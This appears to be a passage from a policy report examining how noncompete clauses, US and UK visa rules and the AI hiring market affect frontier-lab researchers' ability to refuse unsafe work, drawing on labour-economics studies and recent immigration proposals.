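The differences among inventors matter more for AI. Marx and colleagues measured firm-specific skills by how often an inventor's patents cited earlier patents owned by the same company. They measured specialization by how narrow a range of technologies the inventor worked on. The change in the law reduced mobility by a further 11.0% for inventors whose skills were one standard deviation more firm-specific than average, and by a further 12.4% for inventors who were one standard deviation more specialized than average. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete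 Experiment*, the published version, also reports a larger effect for both groups.

The draft explains the result for specialists by comparing a C++ programmer with a speech recognition scientist. The programmer can work in dozens of industries that don't compete with her employer, but most of the companies that want to hire the scientist compete with her employer. A researcher who trains large language models is in the scientist's position. Her valuable skills would ordinarily improve her outside option, but a noncompete keeps her from working for the employers who value them most.

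Firm-specific skills weaken a worker's position. Someone who has spent five years on one lab's internal systems already has less to offer other employers, so she has less leverage if her lab threatens to enforce her noncompete. The lab also has more reason to enforce it, because she is hard to replace.

According to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), Michigan's technical workers became more likely to switch industries after 1985 than similar workers in other states, and those who switched earned less. This suggests their skills were worth less in the new jobs.

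### Oregon and the national evidence

Oregon's 2008 ban on noncompetes covered workers paid by the hour, about two thirds of the state's workforce. Lipsitz and Starr's *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* found that the ban raised these workers' wages by 2% to 3% on average and led more of them to change jobs. Wages were 6% higher five years after the ban, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *How Noncompete Agreements Stifle Workers*.

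The Oregon estimates are for hourly workers, so they provide little direct evidence about AI researchers, who are salaried. But only a minority of Oregon's hourly workers had signed noncompetes. If the whole wage gain had gone to that minority, their wages would have risen by 14% to 21%. Lipsitz and Starr thought the true figure was probably lower, because the ban also helped workers who had never signed a noncompete.

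Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023) tested for such spillovers in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*. They scored each state's noncompete law for every year from 1991 to 2014 on a scale from 0 (North Dakota, which bans noncompetes) to 1 (Florida, which enforced them most readily). The scores changed 73 times. More than 90% of these changes came from judges' rulings in individual disputes, and a state's politics and economy did little to predict them.

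A change from fairly lenient to fairly strict enforcement (from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the scores) lowered average earnings by about 2%. In industries where noncompetes are common, it also reduced job changes by about 2% and moves within the same industry by 3.8%, but had no clear effect on moves to other industries. This fits the earlier point that noncompetes mainly hold back researchers who want to join another lab.

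Johnson and colleagues studied local labor markets that straddle a state border. When one state began enforcing noncompetes more strictly, pay also fell on the other side of the border. The drop was about three quarters as large as when the workers' own state made the change. The estimate is imprecise, but they also found signs that strict enforcement makes job openings scarcer for everyone. This may be because recruiting takes longer when employers can't tell which applicants have noncompetes. If AI labs respond in the same way, DeepMind's noncompetes could weaken the position of London researchers who never signed one, because rivals that expect trouble hiring there would open fewer jobs.

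When unemployment is low, workers get more outside offers to bargain with, and earlier research had found that their pay tends to reflect the best job market since they joined their employer. Johnson and colleagues also found this pattern, but only where noncompetes were hard to enforce. Where enforcement was strict, pay continued to depend on the job market in the year the worker joined.

Workers who could leave may therefore have gained from a strong economy without changing jobs, although some of the gain could have come from moving to better jobs. Of the legal changes, this one comes closest to showing that employers take a threat to leave seriously. An employer that pays a worker more to keep her might also excuse her from a task she objects to, though raising her pay may be easier.

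One of the 73 changes came from *Insulation Corporation of America v. Brobston* (1995), in which a Pennsylvania company dismissed an employee for poor performance and then tried to keep him from working for a competitor. The court would not enforce his noncompete, but it held that employers could sometimes enforce one against a person they had dismissed. In a state with such a rule, a lab could dismiss a researcher for refusing a task and still keep them from working for rival labs.

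### Engineers who left their field

Matt Marx also asked engineers about their own careers. For his 2011 article *The firm strikes back*, he surveyed 1,029 engineers in many fields and interviewed 52 inventors who worked on speech recognition. Speech recognition is a branch of AI, so these inventors are the people in these studies who most resemble today's AI researchers.

Employers had asked nearly half of the surveyed engineers to sign a noncompete. Of the engineers who signed, 32.6% moved to a different industry when they next changed jobs, according to MIT News. Marx and Fleming report that a quarter of the speech recognition inventors who had signed did the same, and the share was considerably lower among those who had not signed. People who took these "career detours" reported lower pay, fading skills and lost contact with their field. One woman with a doctorate and 20 years of experience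 ended up doing data entry.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a study of a change in the law, because companies may ask for noncompetes from people whose careers would have differed anyway. But the interviews describe how people thought about leaving while they still had their jobs. One founder recalled that his more sophisticated employees regularly asked themselves, "what would I do for two years if I couldn't do speech recognition?" A researcher deciding whether to refuse a task would have to judge in much the same way how hard it would be to leave.

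People with money had better ways to deal with noncompetes. Vic Gundotra, a Microsoft executive, agreed to wait a year before starting at Google. Nortel paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive from his noncompete. An AI researcher who has already sold a lot of shares could also afford to wait, and a rival might buy out her noncompete.

Few of the engineers could bargain over the clause. About 70% learned of it only after they had accepted the job, when they had usually turned down other offers. Roughly half learned of it on or after their first day at work.

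### Clauses that work without a court

No former employer had sued any of the interviewees who took a detour. They left their field because they thought they might be sued. Economic Innovation Group's *Noncompete Clauses* (2023) quotes an older observation that for every noncompete that reaches court, thousands deter workers and the companies that might hire them. It also mentions firms that would not hire a junior worker even though they knew the worker's noncompete was probably unenforceable.

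Using a survey of about 11,500 American workers, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found that those with noncompetes changed jobs less often and were less likely to join a competitor, whether or not their state enforced noncompetes. In states that do not enforce them, many workers with noncompetes named the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

Most of them were probably mistaken about the law. Prescott and Starr (2024), using the same survey of 11,505 people, found that workers with unenforceable noncompetes tended to believe that a court would enforce them. In an experiment within the survey, the researchers told some respondents about their state's law. This changed what many of them believed and what they said they would do about a competitor's offer. But the clause still influenced some people who had just learned that it was unenforceable. They may have worried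 about the expense of a lawsuit, even one they would win, or felt bound by their promise.

A ban may therefore free fewer people than it covers unless someone tells them about it. California required employers to notify affected workers by February 2024. A British ban with a similar requirement would probably help more of DeepMind's staff than one without it. AI researchers are likely to be better informed than most workers, since they can afford lawyers and the labs recruiting them have good reason to explain the law. But a researcher who has not started looking for another job may not have talked to either, and she may have only days to decide whether to refuse a task.

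### A trial with 14,000 job offers

*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) describes a randomized trial of noncompetes. An investment company offered about 14,000 freelance recruiters short-term work screening résumés. A random draw decided whether each contract had no noncompete, a noncompete on page seven, or one that the company pointed out from the start. The noncompete barred recruiters from working for competitors anywhere in the United States for six months. Every contract also included a confidentiality promise. About four weeks later, a rival company offered similar work to the recruiters who had signed a contract and received résumés from the first company.

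At first the noncompetes had no detectable effect on who worked for the rival. The first company then sent a message reminding its former recruiters of what they had agreed to. After that, those with the prominent clause were 36% less likely to work for the rival than those without a noncompete, and those with the clause on page seven were 52% less likely. The clauses deterred people even in states where they were unenforceable, and the company had agreed with the researchers never to enforce them anywhere.

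This suggests that a lab could make a researcher more cautious about refusing unsafe work just by mentioning her noncompete. A routine letter from the personnel department might be enough. Releasing workers from their noncompetes seems to have the opposite effect. Recruiters whom the company released several months early were 20% more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than those it had not yet released.

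The trial also tested the main legal justification for noncompetes, that they protect secrets. The recruiters could have passed the first company's confidential résumés to its rival. Recruiters without a noncompete did so no more often than recruiters with one, and Cowgill and colleagues could rule out even a small difference. The confidentiality agreements may have been enough by themselves to protect the résumés. It is less clear that they would be enough in AI, where a researcher can use what she knows without copying a file.

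The trial gives little support to another argument for noncompetes, that workers can demand higher pay in return for signing. Half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page, and only about 1% of all who received an offer tried to negotiate pay. When the company pointed the clause out, the clause reduced acceptances by 15%, about as much as cutting pay by $12 an hour would have.

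These were one-hour assignments, and nobody's career depended on them. A researcher signing a contract worth millions of dollars will presumably read it more carefully. She would also have much more to lose from a lawsuit, so a reminder could worry her more than it worried the recruiters.

### Training, investment and start-ups

The evidence on noncompetes is mixed. Their defenders argue that companies spend more on training and developing technology when staff cannot take the results to a rival. If so, banning noncompetes could leave researchers with fewer skills and fewer good jobs to choose from.

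In 2019 Starr found that workers received more training in states that enforced noncompetes more strictly. They also earned less, so they apparently did not share in the benefits. Doctors, however, earn more in states with stricter enforcement. One study of executives found that stricter enforcement lowered their pay, and another found the opposite. An Austrian ban for low-wage workers had little effect on earnings. Doctors and executives may be better able than most people to demand something in return for signing, and so may senior AI researchers. A researcher who got a larger salary for accepting a noncompete would still find it harder to leave.

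Defenders of noncompetes are partly right about investment. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that stricter enforcement led companies to spend more on research and development. But it also led to fewer patents, fewer job changes by inventors and fewer new businesses. Innovation fell overall despite the higher spending, partly because ideas spread more slowly when inventors stayed at the same company.

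The evidence on start-ups is more mixed. In *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (2017), Gerald Carlino, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, re-examined Michigan's 1985 reversal. He found that the rate of start-up formation hardly changed, while the rate of job creation by start-ups rose slightly. This is evidence against the idea that noncompetes generally stop people from founding companies.

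But Carlino looked at start-ups in general, most of which don't depend on hiring specialists from a competitor. Marx and Fleming report that inventors who changed jobs in Michigan after the reversal were considerably more likely to join large firms. They also cite research on biotechnology, where a company's sale or stock market listing often gives senior staff the money to start their own firms. Fewer of these new firms appeared in states that enforced noncompetes.

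AI research resembles biotechnology more than it resembles the average start-up. A researcher who objects to how every existing lab works may be able to stay in the field only by starting or joining a new one. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements partly about safety. They did so in California, where OpenAI could not have used a noncompete to stop them.

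## Visa rules and studies of sponsored workers' mobility

A researcher on a sponsored visa could not have joined the colleagues who left OpenAI to found Anthropic until the new company sponsored her. If a lab fires her, she has to find another sponsor quickly or leave the United States.

### How many researchers depend on a visa

Most leading AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) traced the careers of people who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings. Of those working at American institutions, including universities as well as companies, about 63% had a foreign first degree, and 38% had taken theirs in China. This is only a rough guide to where people were born. Some company teams are even more international. The New York Times reported that all 11 researchers whom Meta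 first named to its superintelligence lab in 2025 were immigrants.

The share of researchers at American AI labs who hold temporary visas matters more here than the share who are foreign-born, but there appears to be no public figure for it. The labs don't publish one, and the government's lists of H-1B petitions by employer cover every occupation and leave out other kinds of visa. The share on temporary visas must be well below the foreign-born share, because many immigrants in the field have become permanent residents or citizens.

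Visa holders are probably most common among junior staff, because students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, and those who stay usually start work on a student permit before moving to an H-1B. The researchers whose visas make dismissal most dangerous would then also tend to have the least vested equity to fall back on.

### Sixty days to find a new sponsor

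The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. It lasts up to three years and can usually be extended to six. Companies compete in an annual lottery for 85,000 new places, 20,000 of them for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and some nonprofits can sponsor people outside the lottery.

Under a regulation in force since January 2017, an H-1B researcher who resigns or is dismissed may stay in the US for up to 60 days after the last day for which she is paid, or until her authorized stay expires if that comes sooner. Within that time, a new employer must file a petition for her, or she must apply for another status, such as a visitor's or a dependent spouse's. Otherwise she has to leave. She may not work in the meantime, and she gets only one such grace period for each period of authorized stay. The government can shorten the grace period, although US Citizenship and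 Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides visa petitions, has rarely done so, according to Seyfarth's *DHS Strikes Again* (2026). If the lab dismisses her before her visa petition expires, it must offer to pay the reasonable cost of her trip home.

Changing sponsors is fairly easy once a visa holder has an offer. She doesn't have to enter the lottery again, and she can start work as soon as the new employer files a petition, without waiting for approval. But the Labor Department must first certify the terms of the job, which takes up to seven working days. That leaves about seven weeks of her grace period to find an opening, interview and agree on pay. In the earlier example, Researcher A started at a rival after two months, which is a short search by most standards. A visa holder who took that long would be at the end of her grace period.

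A rival lab that badly wants a researcher can hire her within this deadline, but universities often can't, because many hire on an annual calendar. The visa therefore adds the most difficulty for a researcher who objects to what every large lab does and wants to leave the industry.

On September 11, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period for H-1B holders and several other groups. The stated aim is to restore "a direct relationship" between a person's status and the job that justified it, according to the official abstract reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). The government would treat some workers as removable from the country as soon as their jobs ended, de Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*. Public comments closed on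 November 10, and DHS had not issued a final rule by early December.

Shen's (2026) *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* describes what a dismissed worker would face without the grace period. To stay, she would have to apply for visitor status immediately, and USCIS could not decide a new employer's petition until it had approved that application. If she left, the new employer would have to wait for the petition, a visa appointment and her return before she could start work. Shen was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members want to keep hiring these workers, but the change would be severe even allowing for that interest. Seyfarth notes that before 2017, people who lost their jobs generally lost their status at once.

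The proposal could make even objecting too risky for Researcher C, who gave in to an ultimatum because she had a 20% chance of having to leave the country. If that chance rose to 50%, her exit cost would be $2.5 million. At a 50% risk of dismissal, refusing would then cost her an expected $1.25 million, more than the $1.0 million moral cost of doing the work.

Ending the grace period would also give employers something new to bargain with. USCIS normally counts a job as ending on the last day for which the employer pays wages. A lab could keep a dismissed researcher on its payroll while she looked for work, or it could dismiss her the same afternoon. It might offer the extra weeks in return for her silence. (Lawyers disagree about how much protection a worker gets from being on the payroll if she has no work to do.)

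### What happens to a pending green card

A green card gives its holder permanent residence and the right to work for almost anyone. Most employers that sponsor one begin by showing the Labor Department that they could not find a qualified American for the job. They then petition USCIS on the worker's behalf. The date the process began, called the priority date, determines her place in the queue. When she reaches the front, she files her own application for residence.

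What she loses by being dismissed depends heavily on how far she has got:

| When the lab dismisses her | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| Before USCIS approves the lab's petition | Usually nothing; a new employer starts again |
| Less than 180 days after approval | Her place in the queue, but the lab can cancel the approval by withdrawing the petition |
| More than 180 days after approval | Her place in the queue and the approval, which lets a new employer extend her H-1B past six years |
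| Her own application has been pending for less than 180 days | Her place in the queue, but the application usually fails if the lab withdraws its support |
| Her own application has been pending for 180 days or more | The whole case, if her new job is in the same or a similar occupation |
| After she gets the green card | Permanent residence |

These rules come from a 2000 law and a regulation that DHS proposed in *Retention of EB-1, EB-2, and EB-3 Immigrant Workers* (2015) and finalized in 2016. They contain exceptions for fraud and official error.

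The 180-day marks work much like a vesting cliff. A researcher who applied for permanent residence five months ago has a strong reason to put off any confrontation for another month. Her manager may well know this, since the company's lawyers usually handle these applications.

The last stage of the process also restricts what kind of job a sponsored researcher can take. She would clearly stay in the same occupation if she moved from one lab's research team to another's, but she might have trouble showing that a job in AI policy or writing about the industry was similar enough.

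Waiting times for green cards depend on where a person was born, because people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the employment green cards issued in a year. In the main categories, people born in India can wait more than a decade, and people born in China several years. A long queue keeps them on temporary visas, so they face the 60-day limit each time they are dismissed. But it also means that starting the green card process again with a new employer may delay them less. If an Indian-born researcher has eight years left to wait and her first employer's petition has been approved, a new employer can repeat the paperwork while she waits, and she may get her green card no later than she would have otherwise. For someone born in a country with a short queue, starting again could delay the green card by two years or more.

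A strong researcher can avoid much of this by filing her own petition, which her employer can't withdraw. One self-petitioned category is for people of extraordinary ability, and another waives the job offer requirement when a person's work is in the national interest. Published papers, citations and prizes help in both, so AI researchers are better placed to qualify than most engineers, though the advantage is smaller for those whose labs keep their work secret.

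An approved self-petition doesn't by itself let a sponsored researcher stay in the country. She needs her H-1B or another status until she can apply for residence, and people born in India or China have to wait in a queue before they can apply. Once she has applied, she can get a work permit that isn't tied to any employer. Filing early for a self-petitioned green card is probably the most useful thing she can do to make a later refusal credible, and she can do it without telling anyone that she might refuse.

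### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with certain new H-1B petitions. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, USCIS applied this mainly to workers who were outside the country and had no valid H-1B visa. It exempted people already in the United States whose extension or change of status it approved, so an ordinary move between labs did not trigger the payment. Exceptions in the national interest were to be "extraordinarily rare".

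As of October 1, 2026, employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B visa fee (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). A federal judge in Boston had struck it down in June, ruling among other things that it was a tax Congress had not authorized. An appeals court refused to suspend that decision (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*), and on September 30 a judge in Oakland also ruled against the fee. A higher court could still bring it back. Trump has extended the order imposing the fee until September 21, 2027, and a judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025, a ruling the Chamber of Commerce is appealing.

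In *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, DHS has also proposed a permanent charge of $103,265 on petitions that count toward the annual limit. The charge would generally not apply when a worker already counted toward the limit changes employers, according to Fisher Phillips' *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking*. The law firm thought employers were unlikely to pay both this charge and the one under the existing order, because the order would expire before the new fee could begin. The order's extension to 2027 makes that less certain.

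Neither charge would directly affect a dismissed researcher who finds a sponsor within 60 days. But her next employer could have to pay the $100,000 fee if the courts revived it and DHS carried out its plan to end the grace period. Under the USCIS guidance, the fee also applied if the agency found that a worker inside the country was ineligible to extend her stay. A researcher who lost her status on the day she lost her job might well be ineligible.

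This cost would hardly matter to a lab that pays researchers millions, but it would matter to a university or a small safety nonprofit, and the proclamation had no general exemption for them. A researcher who objects to the whole industry would most want to join employers like these.

### Visas that bind more or less

Some researchers at American labs hold visas that tie them to their employer more tightly than the H-1B does. The O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, is popular in AI because it has no lottery. Someone who changes jobs on an O-1 must wait until USCIS approves the new employer's petition, though the employer can pay for a decision within 15 working days. The L-1 lets a multinational company transfer its own staff to the United States, and its holders can't use it to work for an unrelated employer. If Google moved a DeepMind researcher from London to Mountain View on an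 L-1 and she then wanted to join Anthropic, she would need a different status. If she had never held an H-1B, that could mean entering the lottery in March and waiting until October to start.

Recent graduates on a student work permit have somewhat more time. They can be out of work for a total of 90 days in their first year, or 150 days over three years if they get the extension for science and engineering graduates, according to Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status*. These totals include earlier gaps, so someone who spent 40 days looking for her first job would have 50 left in the first year.

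Britain's Skilled Worker visa resembles the H-1B. A licensed employer sponsors the worker, and when the job ends, the Home Office normally shortens the time left on the visa to 60 days. Changing sponsors is harder than in the United States because the worker has to apply for permission again and usually can't start the new job until the Home Office grants it.

The Global Talent visa has none of these restrictions. Applicants need either a listed prize or an endorsement from a recognized body such as the Royal Society. Visa holders can work for any employer, start a company or stop working for a while, and losing a job doesn't affect their right to stay.

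| Status | If the job ends | When she can start a new job |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Up to 60 days to stay | When the new employer files a petition |
| O-1 | Up to 60 days | When USCIS approves the new petition |
| L-1 | Up to 60 days | Not with an unrelated employer |
| US green card | No effect | Immediately |
| UK Skilled Worker | Usually 60 days | When the Home Office approves a new application |
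| UK Global Talent | No effect | Immediately |

For a DeepMind researcher in London, the Skilled Worker visa can make a noncompete much worse. Suppose DeepMind dismisses her and holds her to a six-month noncompete. She has about two months to find a new sponsor, but she can't work for a competitor for six. Unless a university or another employer that doesn't compete with DeepMind sponsors her in time, she has to leave Britain while she waits. Pay during the noncompete would not let her stay if her employment had already ended. Garden leave would be better, because she would still be an employee. A colleague on a Global Talent visa could stay in Britain during the same noncompete.

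In November 2025 the British government proposed raising visa holders' usual wait for permanent residence from five years to ten, though Global Talent holders and people earning more than £125,140 would wait only three. Many of DeepMind's researchers earn that much. An employee who qualified through her salary could therefore lose the three-year route by moving to a lower-paid university job, even if the university sponsored her.

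### Do sponsored workers change jobs?

Critics of the H-1B often describe its holders as indentured to their employers. Studies of how often they change jobs find something milder.

Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2017), in *Inter-firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, used employee records from six large Indian technology companies operating in the United States. A significant number of the companies' guest workers left for other employers. The number varied with their pay and the state of the economy, and more workers left the country when American unemployment was high. This suggests that their mobility depended on jobs being plentiful, as they now are in AI. These companies also often place staff at clients' offices, which probably helped the workers meet other employers.

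In *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), Hunt and Xie used the National Survey of College Graduates, a large federal survey, to compare temporary visa holders with Americans of similar age, education and other characteristics. The two groups changed jobs voluntarily at similar rates, but visa holders were considerably more likely to change jobs when they got their green cards. From the size of this increase, Hunt and Xie estimated that applying for permanent residence had reduced visa holders' mobility by about 20%, meaning that if 10 in every 100 would otherwise have changed jobs in a year, 8 did.

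These results are compatible. Recent immigrants might change jobs more often than Americans if they were free to, since many are early in their careers and took whichever job came with a visa. The visa could therefore be holding them back even if they change jobs as often as Americans do. Following the same kind of worker through a change of status is a better test, and Wang (2021), in *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings*, likewise found more job changes after people obtained a green card. But the timing of a green card isn't random, and some of the increase comes from people who had already decided to leave and were waiting for the card, much as some researchers wait for a vesting date.

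Permanent residence also seems to raise pay. In *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card*, Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow (2012) matched employer-sponsored immigrants with similar people and estimated that getting a green card raised annual pay by about $11,860. Part of the increase presumably reflects a stronger bargaining position, as with the pay gains that followed bans on noncompetes.

The best natural experiment is a reform in the United Arab Emirates that took effect in January 2011. Until then, migrant workers needed their employer's consent to change jobs when their contracts ended. Without it, they generally had to leave the country and could not return to work for six months. The reform removed the consent requirement for workers whose contracts had expired. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Naidu, Nyarko and Wang used payroll and government records to compare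 migrants whose contracts ended shortly before the reform with those whose contracts ended shortly after.

The reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country by about 10%. More of them changed employers, but the drop in departures from the country was larger, so employers kept a larger share of their workers than before. Employers seem to have paid more to keep people once they could no longer rely on the threat that workers would have to leave the country. But they recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less.

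Most of these workers were poorly paid and would often have earned much less at home, whereas an AI researcher sent back to Bangalore or Toronto can find well-paid work. The main result should still apply to AI researchers, because it concerns how an employer treats someone who can leave the job without leaving the country. But the employers gave up money, and nobody recorded whether they also became more willing to let a worker decline a task. The reform also made it easier to change employers only at the end of a contract.

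### Planned moves and sudden dismissals

None of these studies isolates what happens to sponsored workers whose employers dismiss them without warning. They mostly count planned moves, which a visa hinders least. An H-1B researcher who wants to join a rival can interview while still employed, resign after the rival files its petition, and start the next day without using any of her 60-day grace period. If moving could disrupt her green card case, she can delay the move.

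She loses most of these choices when she refuses a task. Her manager decides when to assign it and when to tell her to do it or leave, and she may have only a day to answer. If she loses her job, her grace period starts whether or not any lab is hiring, and whether her application for residence has been pending for 170 days or 190. Two researchers might be equally likely to change jobs in an ordinary year even though only the one with a green card could safely refuse.

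A sponsored researcher is in a much stronger position to refuse unsafe work if she arranges another job first. Once she has a signed offer and the new employer is ready to file her visa petition, her visa makes leaving almost no harder, and she can refuse on nearly the same terms as a citizen. This works for a dispute she can see coming, such as one over a release planned for the spring. It helps much less when the dangerous task arrives unexpectedly, and an offer from another lab seldom stays open for long.

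## Hiring data and surveys: how good AI researchers' alternatives are

Hiring data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that strong outside offers are available mainly to researchers with strong reputations who object to one company's conduct rather than the whole industry's. A rival lab that badly wants such a researcher can replace the equity she forfeits, sponsor her visa and wait for her noncompete to run out. If most researchers could count on such an offer, these obstacles to leaving would hardly matter.

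### Pay and moves between labs

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic, and two colleagues soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, the company's long-time chief scientist, left with three others to found a start-up, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

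Nolan also published figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. It left out managers, executives and interns. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured employee retention using its own database of more than 650 million professionals. Its figures show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

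| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

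The ratio in the table's second column depends more on hiring than on departures. If two labs with 1,000 staff each lose 50 people, and one hires 1,100 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, even though the same share of staff left each. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, by Zeki Data's count, and that growth accounts for much of its high ratio. The figures also vary by source. SignalFire found that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), while Zeki Data's figure for 2025 was three.

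These retention figures don't show whether people stayed because they liked their jobs or because they couldn't afford to leave, nor do they show why others left. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had recently left because of rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. None of these reasons is an objection to unsafe work, but five people are too few to rule that out as a motive.

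Pay has risen along with the competition. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) mentioned reports of packages as high as $10 million, and a year later Meta offered one Apple manager more than $200 million. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) put Anthropic's average cost at about $107,000 per worker per month. That average covers everyone from researchers to recruiters and presumably includes shares, so a typical employee takes home much less.

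TechRepublic noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match the salaries Meta was offering in 2025. A researcher who leaves Meta for Anthropic may therefore have to take a large pay cut.

### Famous researchers, ordinary staff and safety staff

The best-known researchers can leave on almost any terms and can even start their own labs. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round for his London start-up. Axios attributed the demand for such people to their judgment about which ideas to pursue, their experience running enormous experiments, and their ability to attract other scientists. Few employees have all three, and a lab that hires a star may not want the rest of her team.

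Experienced engineers who aren't well known also have decent prospects. SignalFire (2026) found that 12 large technology companies were hiring only 11% fewer engineers than in 2019, although their total hiring had fallen by 25%. Recent graduates are much worse off, since the same companies had cut entry-level hiring by about 65%. Someone two years out of university who works at a leading lab has experience that most of her peers lack, but she would be looking for work in this market if she had to leave the frontier labs.

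Capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, probably have more choice than safety researchers, who study how to keep models under control. Every lab needs capabilities researchers to compete, but it can shrink its safety work and still sell its products. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after creating it. Still, a lab that wants a reputation for safety may compete hard for a well-known safety researcher. Jan Leike, who had co-led that team, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month in what Lazzaro described as an almost identical job. No public dataset appears to track safety researchers separately, so it is hard to tell how many of his less prominent colleagues could have done the same.

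### Skills that only a few companies can use

Much of a frontier researcher's high pay reflects skills that are valuable only at the handful of companies that can afford very large training runs. She may know how to keep a run stable across tens of thousands of chips, or how to predict from small experiments whether a method will work in a very large model. These skills are less general than programming but not specific to one firm. In Michigan, enforceable noncompetes restricted job moves most among inventors with similarly specialized skills.

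Those companies may also ask for the same work. For example, the leading labs are all trying to automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the company's stock market filing, that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Moving to Anthropic would therefore not help someone who had refused this work at OpenAI.

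Her general skills still protect her from real hardship. She could work as a software engineer, or apply machine learning to robotics or biology. Zeki Data found that DeepMind was gaining staff in those fields, sometimes competing for them with the chipmaker Nvidia. She would probably earn less than at a frontier lab, but much more than most people.

Universities, government institutes and nonprofits suit researchers who want to keep working on advanced AI without building it for a lab, but they pay far less than labs do. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has advertised research jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Anthropic spends more than the top of that range on an average employee in two months. New computer science professors at American research universities typically earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Some well-funded safety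 nonprofits offer more than $250,000, but none can offer shares that might multiply in value.

Universities and government institutes also have far less computing power than leading AI companies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 of the specialized chips used to train models, while Meta was planning to acquire 350,000. The AI Security Institute can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 such chips, which is a lot for a public body but few compared with the number in a leading lab's data centers.

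How much this matters depends on what she wants to study. Nobody can train a frontier model on 68 chips, but testing an existing one takes much less computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it reviewed internal data that few academics see. A safety researcher who specializes in testing models can therefore leave the labs and still use most of her skills, while an expert in large training runs usually can't.

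### Time away and a reputation for refusing

No study appears to have measured how fast an AI researcher's skills go out of date. The engineers who told Marx that their skills had faded were describing their own careers in other fields, at a time when technology changed more slowly. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. If that is right, and the rest of the field is keeping up, a researcher who waits out a six-month noncompete today misses about as much progress as she once would have in a year.

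Some of her skills, such as designing good experiments, should last longer than that, though particular training methods can become obsolete in months. AI tools may also help her catch up. But a researcher outside the labs can learn less from published work than she could a few years ago. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months and had tightened its internal reviews. If her own best work is unpublished, she also has less to show a new employer.

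The evidence on whether labs avoid people known for refusing is anecdotal. Anthropic hired Leike within weeks of his saying publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he was famous, he was joining a company that former OpenAI staff had founded partly over safety, and he had resigned rather than refused a task. A junior engineer fired for insubordination might find it much harder to get hired, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down.

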